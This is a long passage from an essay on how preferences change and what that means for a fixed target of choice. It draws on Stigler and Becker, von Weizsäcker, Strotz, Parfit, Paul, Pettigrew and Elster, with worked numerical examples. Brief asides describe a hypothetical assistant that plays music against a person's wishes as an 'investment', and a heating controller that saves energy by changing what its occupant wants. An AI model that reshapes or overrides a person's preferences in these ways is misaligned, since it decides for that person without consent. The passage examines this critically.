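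March (1978) put part of this more cautiously in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, arguing that a rational choice involves two guesses, one about its uncertain consequences and one about the chooser's own uncertain future preferences. When Maya buys her season ticket in September, she has to guess how well the quartet will play six months later and how much she will care by then. If she is very unsure how much she will care, going to a few concerts may be the best way to find out what she wants. Econlib (2013) quotes Knight making a similar point earlier, that we strive "to find our real wants, more than to get what we want".

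These claims would cause a controller different amounts of trouble. If Maya's preference only changes over time, a controller with regular readings can follow it. If she has a preference but doesn't yet know what it is, the controller can let her try things. But if Buchanan is right that she has no preference until she chooses, any set point before then is a guess about something that doesn't exist. It is hard to see how anyone could tell the last two cases apart, because Maya's report in the spring that she loves quartets would be the same whether the concerts had revealed her taste or produced it.

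### Fixed tastes and growing skill

George Stigler, who had written his doctoral thesis under Knight, took the opposite side with his Chicago colleague Gary Becker. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they reinterpreted the old saying that there is no disputing about tastes. They proposed treating tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which people do not argue about because the mountains are there, will be there next year, and are the same for everyone. Knight had died by 1977, but in *De gustibus est disputandum*, Emmett later wrote the reply he imagined Knight would have given.

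Stigler and Becker argued that people ultimately want things they produce for themselves from goods, time and skills, rather than the goods themselves. For example, a listener produces "music appreciation" from time spent listening and from what they call music capital, which consists of training and the effects of earlier listening. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answered that his taste stays the same and he gets better at listening, so each unit of appreciation takes him less time to produce.

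Some invented numbers show how this works for Maya. An hour of film always yields 5 units. An hour of music yields

$$2 + 0.1S$$

units, where $S$ is the number of hours of music she has already heard. At the start, music yields 2 units and she chooses the film. After 10 hours it yields 3, and she still chooses the film. After 30 hours the two are equal, and from then on she chooses music. Anyone watching would say that her preference had reversed, but the same two formulas applied throughout.

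If Maya always took whichever option was better for the next hour, she would never choose music. She might choose it if she looked further ahead. Her first 30 hours of music would yield 103.5 units, 46.5 fewer than the same time spent on films. After that, each hour of music is worth a little more than a film, and she would break even at 61 hours. Taking up music would leave her 195 units better off if she had 100 hours of leisure ahead of her, but 27.5 units worse off if she had only 50. So a young woman and her grandmother could have identical tastes, and only the young woman would find it worthwhile to start. Stigler and Becker use this reasoning to explain why the old change their ways less than the young when a society changes permanently: they have fewer years in which to benefit from new skills.

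In harmful addictions, past use has the opposite effect and makes the same pleasure harder to produce. Suppose a dose of heroin gives a new user 10 units of euphoria but later gives her only 5. If she then settles for 8 units, she needs 1.6 doses instead of one. She uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, again without a change in her tastes.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a change in what people believe. Suppose a woman thinks a £60 pair of shoes will bring her 3 units of prestige, at £20 a unit. After an advertising campaign she thinks it will bring her 4, so prestige now seems to cost £15 a unit and she buys more shoes. The analysis is the same if the advertisement is false, because Stigler and Becker count knowledge "whether real or fancied". So even if her tastes stayed the same, as they claim, the advertising may not have done her any good.

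On this theory, the target is the total yield of everything a person produces for herself. Nobody sets this target and nothing changes it, so a controller would measure error the same way before and after Maya's switch. A controller that had recorded "films, not music" in September would be wrong by the spring, but one that had the two formulas and a count of her hours would not.

An assistant using the formulas would also have a reason to interfere. If Maya has 100 hours ahead, it should play quartets for 30 of them, even though she would rather be watching films during that time. Stigler and Becker would consider this a sound investment on her behalf. Buchanan would presumably answer that the assistant was deciding what sort of person she should become. They could agree about what she watches or listens to every evening and still disagree about whether the assistant needed her permission.

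### Rational addiction and the case of milk

In 1988 Becker and Kevin Murphy expanded the treatment of harmful habits into a full theory of rational addiction. In this theory, smoking today makes a smoker want cigarettes more tomorrow, and she takes this into account when she decides how much to smoke. If the government announces a tax for next year, the theory predicts that she will start cutting down now, because a strong habit will soon be more expensive. A smoker who didn't look ahead would not cut down until the price rose.

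The first results were encouraging. In 1994 Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found that Americans smoked less when past or future cigarette prices were higher, and that their response to price was almost twice as large in the long run as in the short run. In 2001 Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found that smokers responded to state tax increases after legislators passed them but before they took effect. They also showed that smokers who look ahead but later reject their own plans would respond similarly, so the finding does not show that smokers follow one consistent plan.

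In 2004 Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the standard test for rational addiction to milk, eggs and oranges, and found that they looked rationally addictive too. They traced the problem to the use of population totals, in which one year's consumption closely resembles the next year's. It is fairly well established that many smokers look ahead, but the evidence that an unchanging utility function guides them is much weaker, because the standard test can give the same result for goods that aren't addictive.

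### A fixed criterion for any record of choices

Maya's case was easy because a single count explained her switch. If she had gone back to films after 80 hours, and then given up both for gardening, explaining her choices would have required more terms in the formulas, but it is always possible to add enough.

At least one fixed scoring rule always fits what a person did. We can build one by listing each of her choices with its date and everything that had happened to her up to then. The rule gives a score of 1 to the option she took on each date after that history, and 0 to every option she turned down. It never changes, and each of her choices gets the highest score available at the time. No two entries can contradict each other, because no date and history ever occur twice. The proof by Carroll and colleagues took a rule for scoring complete histories as given, and this method always provides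 one that fits the person's choices.

A rich enough fixed criterion can describe any change of preference, so Knight and Buchanan cannot refute it by pointing to a person who changed, however deeply. But this success means little, because the rule of 1s and 0s gives no score to anything Maya might do tomorrow.

It also leaves open whether a change was good for her. We could alter the original formulas by subtracting 4 units from both options once she has heard more than 30 hours of music, as if the music had made her restless. At 40 hours she would then get 2 units from music and 1 from a film, instead of 6 and 5. She chooses music in either case. Under the original formulas she is better off than when she watched films for 5 units an hour, but under the altered ones she is much worse off. If she always picks the better option for the next hour, her choices can't show which set of formulas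 is right, and an assistant would need to know that to decide whether to introduce her to music.

### Whether the theory predicts anything

A theory that can accommodate every possible choice may rule nothing out, a complaint Knight had made earlier. He wrote that a science of conduct is possible only if it is so abstract that we learn little or nothing from it about what people actually do. Economists can safely say that a man prefers more wealth to less because "wealth" covers whatever he happens to want.

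Stigler and Becker conceded that nobody could directly prove their hypothesis that tastes are stable. They also called it "trivial", in the sense that it merely tells economists to apply their usual reasoning as widely as they can. But they argued that the alternative is worse, because an economist who can say "tastes changed" can explain anything without investigating further. If she assumes that tastes are stable, she has to look for a change in prices, incomes or skills, and the laws of demand limit what she can claim to have found.

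They also predicted that if people follow fashion to gain distinction, it should be strongest in things that other people see and that wear out fairly soon. There should be fashions in clothes but not in car pistons, and more fashion in furniture than in houses. When getting ahead of fashion takes time rather than money, as with reading the books that everyone is discussing, the lower-earning member of a couple should do more of it.

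These are real predictions, but they come mostly from the extra assumptions about distinction and time, and little from the assumption of stable tastes. For example, the 1977 article led readers to expect that a tax would have only a small effect on how much addicts use, while in the later theory the effect of a lasting price rise grows over the years. Both versions keep the utility function fixed, but they make different assumptions about how past consumption affects present choices.

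The defenders have the stronger argument about research habits. When an economist can measure Maya's skill separately, it is more useful to guess that her skill changed than that her taste did. If $S$ is hours of listening, the formulas imply that she will switch at 30 hours, not at 10 or 300, and this prediction could easily turn out to be wrong. But if the economist infers her music capital from her now liking music, he has only given the change of taste another name.

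### When tastes depend on past consumption

Another reason economists want tastes to stay fixed is that they judge an economy by how well it satisfies those tastes. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares tastes that depend on the economy to a measuring rod whose length varies with the table it measures. He adds that such a rod might still be useful if one knew how its length varied.

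His model is similar to the one in which an occupant's preferred temperature drifted towards that of her room. As von Weizsäcker (2005) set it out in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, past consumption leaves a trace $q$, which shapes present tastes:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = Qx - \alpha q$$

Here $x$ is what the person consumes now, $Q$ determines how strongly it adds to the trace, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the trace fades. If $Q$ and $\alpha$ both equal 1 and there is only one good, $q$ moves towards $x$.

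Unlike Stigler and Becker, von Weizsäcker refuses to compare utility numbers across different tastes. His only test for an improvement is whether a person prefers the new situation to the one she has just left, given her tastes at the moment of the change.

A series of changes can leave a person worse off even if she judges each one an improvement. Suppose Vera has 4 jars of honey and 10 loaves of bread, and always gives triple weight to whichever she currently has less of. She has less honey, so she values her goods at 3 × 4 + 10 = 22. A trader offers her 8 jars and no bread in exchange, which she values at 3 × 8 = 24, and she accepts. Bread now counts triple, so she values her 8 jars at only 8. The trader then offers 2 jars and 3 loaves for them, which she values at 2 + 3 × 3 = 11, and she accepts again. She ends up with less honey and less bread than she started with.

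Honey is again the scarcer good, so Vera values what she has at 9. If the trader offered to give back her original 4 jars and 10 loaves, she would value them at 22 and accept, and he could start over.

A controller that tracked Vera's current preferences perfectly would make the same mistake she did. At every step it would read her weights correctly and give her something she preferred, but it would treat those weights as if they would stay the same after the trade, even though they depend on her current stock. A fixed criterion would have protected her here. If she had always scored a bundle as three times the scarcer good plus the more plentiful one, her original goods would have scored 22, the honey alone 8 and the final bundle 9, so she would have turned down the first offer.

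Von Weizsäcker rules out such circles by requiring tastes to favour what a person already has. If she prefers A to B while used to B, she must prefer A at least as firmly once she is used to A. He calls such tastes adaptive. Vera's are the opposite, since getting used to a bundle makes her value it less. His *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) summarises the result that, where past consumption influences preferences, series of improvements never lead in a circle if and only if preferences are adaptive.

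Vera's sister Nina has the opposite habit and gives triple weight to whichever good she has more of. With 4 jars and 10 loaves, she values her goods at 4 + 30 = 34 and the trader's 8 jars at only 8, so she refuses. Every trade Nina does accept raises the total she gets by tripling her more plentiful good and adding the scarcer one. Her tastes may then shift, but only in favour of what she has just acquired, which raises the total further or leaves it unchanged. Since each trade raises the total and nothing lowers it, she can never return to where she began.

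Von Weizsäcker proves that, under certain conditions, a number of this kind exists for his own model. He calls it a quasi-utility function, and it is higher for one bundle than for another exactly when a path of improvements leads from the second to the first. This matters for the question of fixed targets because the person's tastes change in the model, and a fixed criterion follows from how they change, so nobody has to choose it in advance or construct it afterwards from a list of her choices.

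One demanding condition of the 2005 proof is that a person facing the same prices and income must eventually buy the same things, whatever her initial tastes. Nina does not meet this condition. If she can afford either 10 jars of honey or 11 loaves of bread and is used to honey, she will keep buying 10 jars. If she were used to bread, she would buy 11 loaves, which score 33 on her number compared with 30 for the honey. In the 2013 draft, von Weizsäcker acknowledges that when the outcome depends on initial tastes, a consumer will very probably settle on the best option nearby and miss a better one further off.

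### Improvements that nobody would want

Von Weizsäcker's test rules out a series of preferred steps that leads in a circle, but not one that leads steadily somewhere bad. The heating controller that saved energy by changing what its occupant wanted passes the test if the heating penalty represents her own money, because she prefers each small drop in temperature when it comes and the path never turns back. Once she has fully adapted to a temperature, it causes her no discomfort, so she ranks temperatures only by how much she pays for heating. The resulting fixed ranking puts 18 °C above 22 °C, 10 °C above 18 °C, and the outside temperature of 0 °C above them all.

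Real people would stop adapting long before that. Even so, the example shows how much depends on von Weizsäcker's Improvement Axiom, the assumption that a person prefers a path of improvements to staying where she is, even if she knows her tastes will change on the way. This is a modest meta-preference, since it does not require her to predict what she will want in twenty years.

Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds the axiom plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less plausible for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. A man who drinks a little more each month may welcome each increase when it comes, but in January he could still prefer staying as he is to becoming the person who will welcome them. Vanberg also points out that the axiom introduces preferences over whole sequences, while the rest of the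 theory concerns what a person wants at one moment.

Vanberg's other objection is about who decides. Nina has 10 jars of honey, worth 30 to her, and would refuse to exchange them for 11 loaves of bread, worth 11. But she would accept a mixture of 7.6 jars and 7.7 loaves, worth 30.5. She would then have more bread than honey, so bread would count triple. The mixture would now be worth 30.7 to her and the 11 loaves 33, so she would accept the loaves. The quasi-utility function ranks the 11 loaves above the 10 jars from the start. It seems to follow that a planner may impose the exchange at once, as a parent may force a child to practise the piano. Vanberg doubts that this respects Nina's liberty. He contrasts this reasoning with the view that a person should be allowed to choose for herself, which needs no single correct ranking and holds whether or not her tastes are adaptive.

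There is reason to think many tastes are adaptive. Vanberg accepts that people tend to want more of what they are used to, and experiments on preference change have found a similar bias towards what people already have. He is less convinced by von Weizsäcker's indirect argument that human behaviour would be unpredictable if tastes worked like Vera's. Much behaviour is unpredictable, and tastes might follow some third pattern.

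In his 2013 draft, von Weizsäcker praises "preference entrepreneurs", who launch products that most people would have voted against and win their approval afterwards. He considers this a great advantage of markets over majority decisions, because adaptive tastes make majorities favour what they already have. He may well be right about a product like a piano. But people with adaptive tastes tend to favour whatever they have got used to, so some of the approval would have come whatever the product's merits, and a cigarette company could cite the same kind of evidence.

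## Decisions that change the person who decides

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond described a "potential addict", someone who is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Call her Kate. She would like to try the drug once and stop, but if she tries it she will want to carry on. Her decision has three branches:

```
Now              After one dose      Outcome

├── refuse ────────────────────────  never tries it
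└── try it ───┬── stop ────────────  tries it once
              └── carry on ────────  becomes addicted
```

Suppose she scores the outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Kate's score now | Kate's score after one dose |
|---|---|---|
| Never tries it | 5 | no longer possible |
| Tries it once | 6 | 3 |
| Becomes addicted | 0 | 8 |

If Kate is naive, she chooses to take one dose because that outcome has the highest score in the first column, 6, and she assumes that she will keep to her plan. After that dose, the second column applies and she keeps taking the drug, which is the worst of the three outcomes by her original scores. A controller that tracked her current preferences perfectly would have supplied the drug both times and found no error.

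If Kate foresees that she won't stop after one dose, she refuses the drug, because refusing gives her 5 and starting gives her 0. She could do better by binding herself in advance. If a friend agrees to take the rest of the drug away, and the arrangement lowers her total by 0.5, she can try it once and end up with 5.5.

Kate's foresight makes her choices look inconsistent from outside. If only one dose existed, she would buy it, because she scores taking one dose at 6 and taking none at 5. When the dealer has plenty, she refuses even the first dose, although it is the only one she wants. No single ranking of the three outcomes fits both choices, but her first column of scores explains both when combined with her prediction of what she will do later. She allows for her later behaviour as a heating engineer allows for a draught, and her original scores remain the target throughout.

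### Plans that a later self will not carry out

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) had already shown that plans can break down in this way without drugs or surprises. People usually care less about a pleasure the further off it is. If this discount depends on the distance from today, a person's ranking of two future pleasures can reverse as the pleasures get closer.

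Suppose Leo has a voucher that will buy either a takeaway on Saturday, worth 6 to him, or a restaurant meal on Sunday, worth 9. He weights today's pleasures at 1, tomorrow's at 0.5 and those two days away at 0.4. On Friday the takeaway scores 3 and the restaurant 3.6, so he plans to wait. On Saturday the takeaway scores 6 and the restaurant 4.5, so he orders the takeaway.

If Leo's weights had been 1, 0.8 and 0.64, he would have preferred the restaurant on both days. Strotz proved that, in his model, people can be sure of keeping to their plans only if the weight falls by the same proportion in every period. He suspected that most of us are born with weights more like Leo's and that our parents train us out of them.

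Leo's formula is the same on Friday and Saturday, but one of its inputs is the distance in time from today, which changes overnight. So a fixed formula gives him two incompatible targets and no reason to prefer either. Shefrin (2025) observes that economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean this kind of change of mind, such as putting off a task until tomorrow and then putting it off again.

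Strotz described two remedies, which correspond to Kate's refusal and her arrangement with her friend. In "consistent planning", Leo chooses the best plan among those he will actually follow. In "precommitment", he gives the voucher to his sister until Sunday. Strotz had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. Schelling (1980) gives the example of Christmas savings accounts, which banks offer to people who are poor at saving. This behaviour is hard to explain with stable tastes, because someone whose utility function never changed would have no reason to accept a loss to protect herself from her own later choices.

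However, binding oneself limits later choices. Strotz thought people did not do it more often because they are unsure what they will want later and what opportunities they will have, and because they are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

He doubted that economists could settle which self should decide. A person over time is "an infinity of individuals", he wrote, and comparing their interests raises the same problems as comparing those of different people. He suggested letting people bind themselves as long as the binding starts a couple of years later. Mr Smith is probably as good a judge as anyone of how to divide his money between his 1960 and 1970 selves, but he is less reliable when his present self is one of the parties.

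Strotz's rule is sensible for Leo. A month ahead, he would presumably give the two days almost equal weight and choose the restaurant. But the rule is less helpful when two selves disagree about what is worth having, whereas Leo's Friday and Saturday selves disagree only about how much timing matters.

### The Russian nobleman's promise

Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) retells a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit about such a disagreement. A young Russian nobleman will inherit a large estate in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of her husband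 as a "corrupted later self".

He does lose them. When he inherits the land, he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. She refuses, because she believes that the man she promised no longer exists and that nobody else can release her.

Parfit (1973) distinguishes two relations between different times in a person's life. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Continuity requires only a chain of such links. A man of sixty may remember nothing of a particular day when he was twenty, but his memory is continuous with that day if on every day since then he remembered the day before. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit thought that when it is weak we can reasonably speak of an earlier and a later self.

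This explains why the wife might keep her promise, but it weakens her husband's right to ask for it. If the older man is in effect a different person, the young man gave away land that someone else was going to own. Parfit accepts that weaker psychological connections between earlier and later selves can make past commitments less binding.

We may also side with the young man because we like his ideals. Suppose he had been a harsh landlord who feared that age would make him kind, and signed a document to keep the rents high whatever he said later. Most readers would presumably want his wife to tear it up. The two stories differ only in which self is generous, so a controller that always obeyed the earlier self would enforce the high rents.

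Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives a milder version in which neither self seems corrupted. Fernando's pension scheme offers to send a tenth of his payments to effective charities after he retires, and he cannot reverse the decision. He now wants to accept, but he knows that once retired he will prefer to give the money to his children.

We might settle some of these cases by denying that the person's values have changed, as Pettigrew does for temptation. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is frightened on his deathbed and feels drawn to call a priest. According to Pettigrew, Bill still has his atheist values, but fear interferes with the usual connection between his values and his actions. He therefore should not call the priest, and this conclusion does not depend on his past values. Brenda, also an atheist, is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican that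 she converts. After a car accident on the way home, she asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks this is at least permissible because her values did change.

If Kate's craving is like Bill's fear, her target never changed, and the second column of her table records interference. This seems right for many addicts, though perhaps not all. But Bill and Brenda would make the same request to the same nurse, so to distinguish them we have to know how each came to make it. The nobleman's change of heart was more like Brenda's than Bill's.

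### Choosing whether to become a parent

Each person so far has known what the options were like. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that someone deciding whether to have a first child does not know this.

She begins with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a brilliant scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour, but when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Beforehand, she could not know whether seeing red would delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

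Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches us something that, in practice, we could not have learned any other way. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is an example, although it rarely changes a person's life. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that such changes aren't always for the better, since war may make one soldier kinder and another more callous. According to Paul, having a first child is usually transformative in both ways.

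She argues that to choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each important outcome. People in modern Western culture are supposed to decide whether to have a child by imagining what having one would be like for them. But they cannot know this until they have had one, so they cannot rationally assign it even a rough value. She concludes that choosing on this basis is not rational, whether the person decides for or against having children.

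Paul does not argue that anyone is wrong to have children or to remain childless. People once had children because they needed an heir or more farm workers, and her argument does not challenge those reasons. The rules that decision theorists offer for choosing under ignorance, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, do not solve the problem she raises, because they can handle unknown probabilities but still need values for the outcomes.

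Paul argues that we cannot learn what having a child is like by asking parents or babysitting a niece, just as Mary could not learn what red looks like from lectures.

Paul may be right about that, but a choice only requires a comparison, and other people can supply one. Suppose you are in Australia and cannot decide between Vegemite and marmalade. If nine out of ten visitors with tastes like yours said they would rather have skipped breakfast than eaten the Vegemite, you would have good reason to order marmalade, even though you still would not know what Vegemite tastes like. Paul considers a related proposal, listing outcomes such as "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting", and objects that we do not know how intense either would be. The example avoids this problem because the visitors compared eating Vegemite with skipping breakfast, which is familiar to you.

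The same calculation could work for parenthood. If 60 per cent of parents who resembled you put their lives 2 points above what they would have been without children, and 40 per cent put them 1 point below, the expected gain would be 0.8 points. Paul replies to this kind of statistical reasoning partly by arguing that the evidence is not good enough. The studies she cites do not show that parents are better off on average. Many find lower life satisfaction among parents with children at home, while others find that fathers are more satisfied and mothers are not. She also doubts that people can tell which group they will end up in.

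Her other answer concerns Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy. If Sally looks at the averages and decides against having one, she chooses rationally but has to ignore her own feelings, which seems bizarre. This dilemma is less severe than Paul suggests. If women who share Sally's feelings tend to enjoy motherhood more than others do, then her feelings are evidence, and she needn't ignore them. Better studies might show whether they do. According to the Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague, Xie, have been surveying expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they learned something profound that they could not have learned otherwise.

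Testimony therefore answers much of the argument about ignorance, but it doesn't address the change in values. When a father says that he wouldn't swap his Saturdays for his old ones, he is judging by the values that fatherhood gave him. Pettigrew, who spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt, noticed this among his friends. After a child arrived, some of them liked their friends as much as ever, but they now ranked time with the child above time with friends, when before they had ranked it below. So even with perfect testimony, a prospective parent would have two scores for the same life, one based on her present values and one based on the values she would acquire.

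### Working towards a value one does not yet hold

The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that such a change is a gradual process rather than a leap that follows a single decision. In a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, Thomason gives the example of people who become parents. They imagine having children, read about it, and spend time with other people's children, and the decision to have a child is one step in this longer process. Callard calls the process aspiration, meaning the work by which we come to care about something new.

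The Philosophical Quarterly's review, also titled *Aspiration*, gives the example of Gina, a college student who wonders whether to take a music appreciation course. She does not care much for classical music, but she has glimpsed enough of its value to be dissatisfied with her present tastes. She hopes to gain something from the course but does not know what it is, and if she did, she would already value it.

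Suppose Gina takes a music course to learn to appreciate classical music, and a classmate takes it for a good grade. The classmate has an ordinary target, since he knows what an A is and can stop when he gets one. If Gina got an A but still didn't appreciate string quartets, she would feel that the course had failed. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard describes someone like her as reasoning from a grasp of music's value that she knows is defective. Her reason for going to class is "proleptic" because it anticipates a fuller reason that she will understand only later.

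Gina's old values cannot serve as the set point, because an hour of Brahms is a poor use of an evening by those values, and a controller that used them would steer her towards the cinema instead. Her new values can't serve either. She cannot state them yet, and they may turn out differently from anything she now imagines, so nobody can measure her distance from them. Her teacher could supply a target by telling her what to listen for, but it would be his. If she came out of the course loving jazz instead, she might regard it as a great success while his measure showed an error.

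*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critique of the book, describes Callard's theory as more baffling than enlightening. It argues that her aspirants have only an intellectual respect for the things they pursue, and no actual desire to do them. A real Gina might have enjoyed a tune in a film and wanted to hear more. Her old values would then explain the first few steps, and simple feedback from her enjoyment might carry her some of the way. But she would not learn from liking the tune what it is to hear the rest of the sonata well, or why she should persist with the slow movement that bores her.

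The American philosopher John Dewey treated targets in a similar way half a century before Hammond. He used the term "ends-in-view" for aims that people form to guide what they are doing now and revise as they go. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he remarked that people were already shooting when they set up targets to make their shooting better and more interesting. He later discussed Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down more houses to get it again. The villagers go wrong because they hold on to the end without considering what they destroy to reach it.

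Dewey's account fits the cellist Tom, who stopped being satisfied with playing that had pleased him a year earlier. The piece he first wanted to learn guided his practice, and practising it taught him to want a better tone. But if feedback corrects the aim as well as the action, there must be some way to tell a good correction from a bad one. Dewey judged a revised aim by whether it resolves the difficulty that prompted the revision. This test may often be good enough in practice, but people can also disagree about what counts as a difficulty, which leads back to the regress of targets.

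Two of Pettigrew's examples count against the view that an option is right if the person choosing it will be glad of it after the decision has changed her.

Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel, but writing it would raise her standards. Suppose that not writing scores 5, and that the novel scores 7 by her present standards and 3 by the higher ones. If she writes it, she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had. The rule therefore rejects both options.

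Deborah wants a baby but has a virus, and a child she conceives now would probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. But if she conceives now, she will most likely love the child so much that she would not exchange it for any other, including the healthy one she could have had. She would be glad afterwards either way, so the rule accepts both choices, yet surely she should wait.

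### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew himself proposes a compromise between the old values and the new ones. He treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. Each member scores every option, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average score, where the weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If she is unsure of the outcomes, she uses her present beliefs to calculate the expected average. Her past beliefs need no separate weight, because a rational person's present beliefs already take account of what she used to know.

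Suppose Elena scores having a child at 3 by her present values, and would score it at 9 by the values she would have as a mother. Not having a child scores 6 now and would score 6 later. If her present self has weight $w$, having a child scores

$$3w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 6w$$

and not having one scores 6 whatever the weight. At $w = 0.4$ the child scores 6.6, so she should have it. At $w = 0.6$ it scores 5.4, so she shouldn't. The verdict flips when her present self's weight passes one half.

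Once someone has chosen the weights, a weighted combination of present and future selves' preferences is a fixed criterion in the broad sense, with changing values as its inputs. It improves on picking one self because a mild preference today does not override a strong and lasting one later, and a future self cannot determine the decision merely by being different.

But it does require the scores of different selves to share a scale. If Elena's later self scored the child at 7.5 instead of 9, she would still rank the two lives in the same order. At $w = 0.4$, however, the child's average would fall to 5.7, which would reverse the verdict. Von Weizsäcker refused to compare utility numbers across different tastes for this sort of reason. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to the problem and sets out several ways to match the scales.

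Another difficulty is that a different future self judges each option. The mother who scores having the child at 9 will exist only if Elena has the child. An option can therefore score well because it produces a self who is easily pleased. Suppose a drug would make Elena score a life of watching the washing machine at 20. With $w = 0.6$, that life would average 8 even if she now scores it at 0, which is higher than either of her real options.

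Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a related problem for governments that "nudge" people towards certain choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes the people it affects better off as judged by themselves. But if a nudge leads people to an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because their values changed. The same worry applies to any controller that can influence which future self's preferences count.

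The verdict can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes, for example as "a child" or as "a shy child" and "an outgoing child". Pettigrew acknowledges this and replies that the description should include everything that any of a person's past, present or possible future selves cares about. This seems right in principle, but Elena would then have to list what she would care about as a mother, so part of Paul's problem remains.

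### Where the weights come from

Everything in Elena's case turns on whether $w$ is above or below one half, and her scores do not determine it.

Pettigrew argues that a present self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves owes their preferences some weight. The argument draws on what we owe other people. For example, Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to help with Roshni's education, and hoped that she would go to university. After the grandmother's death, it seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight. Pettigrew applies the same reasoning to Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician, then suddenly lost interest and now wants to study physics. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practise and to study, and that studying got her a place at university. How much weight she owes their preferences depends on an exchange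 rate between sacrifice and influence, and different rates give different versions of the principle.

Giving even a small weight to a past self's preferences can change a decision. Suppose Elena gives her present self a weight of 0.375 and her future self 0.625, so that having a child scores 6.75 and a childless life scores 6. Suppose also that her past self saved for years to travel alone, and scored a child at 0 and a childless life at 8. If the past self gets a weight of 0.2 and the other two weights shrink in proportion, the score for having a child falls to 5.4 and the score for a childless life rises to 6.4.

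Not everyone will accept the analogy with Roshni, because her grandmother never changed her mind and Blandine did. They could say that Blandine abandoned her old values and owes them nothing. Pettigrew replies that, if we think of Blandine as a series of selves, the earlier selves abandoned nothing, because they ceased to exist with their values intact, as the grandmother did. This is consistent, but it depends on taking Parfit's talk of selves more literally than many people will want to.

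The weights may change too. Suppose the rule always gives the present self a weight of 0.6. Elena decides against having a child because that option scores 3 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.4 = 5.4. If she then becomes a mother by accident, her present self will be the mother, the child will score 3 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.6, and she will conclude that having it was the better option all along. As in Leo's case, the rule stays the same, but the present self it refers to changes.

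She could instead fix the weights by date, so that Elena at thirty always has a weight of 0.6. The calculation would then give the same result whenever she did it. But Elena at forty might see no reason to accept an allocation that Elena at thirty had made in her own favour, much as the nobleman saw no reason to accept his document.

Perhaps the selves could settle the weights between them. Suppose the present Elena thinks she should have 0.6 and the mother 0.4, while the mother thinks the present Elena should have 0.2 and she herself 0.8. We can average their opinions about the weights, using the weights themselves. If we start from 0.6, the present self's share becomes

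$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

and if we repeat the calculation it falls to 0.376, then to about 0.35, and approaches one third. If we start from the mother's figure of 0.2, it rises towards one third as well. At one third the child scores 7, so Elena should have it.

The regress ends and both starting points lead to the same answer, which is encouraging. But that answer depends on each self being willing to give the other a share. If the present Elena had claimed all the weight and the mother had still offered her 0.2, the same calculation would have moved the present self's share towards 1. The present self would then have controlled the whole decision by refusing to compromise, and the child would have scored 3.

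## Preferences that adjust to what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox jumps at a bunch of grapes, fails to reach them, and walks away saying that they are sour. Unlike Elena and the young nobleman, he could not foresee his change of heart. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable, the philosopher Jon Elster asked what to make of people who stop wanting what they cannot have.

The fox in the fable may wrongly believe that the grapes are sour, and tasting one could correct him. But if he knows they are sweet and no longer wants them because he can't reach them, he has made no mistake. Elster called such a preference adaptive, meaning that it has adjusted to the available options. Von Weizsäcker later used the same word for tastes that favour what a person already has, a related but different idea.

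Like the error in a cold room, the fox's error can disappear in two ways. Someone can bring him a ladder so that he can reach the grapes, or he can stop wanting them. A survey of his satisfaction would give the same result in both cases, even though he gets to eat the grapes only in the first.

Elster used this as an argument against utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If a landowner fences off the vineyard and the fox stops wanting grapes because of the fence, his indifference is a poor argument for keeping it, even though he seems no worse off when judged by his wants.

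### Losing a want and giving one up

Elster thought only some adjustment to circumstances was suspect. He contrasted the fox with people who practise what he called character planning, such as a Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want only what she can get. A meta-preference guides the Stoic's change, whereas the fox's happens without his knowledge, through a drive to escape the discomfort of wanting what he cannot have.

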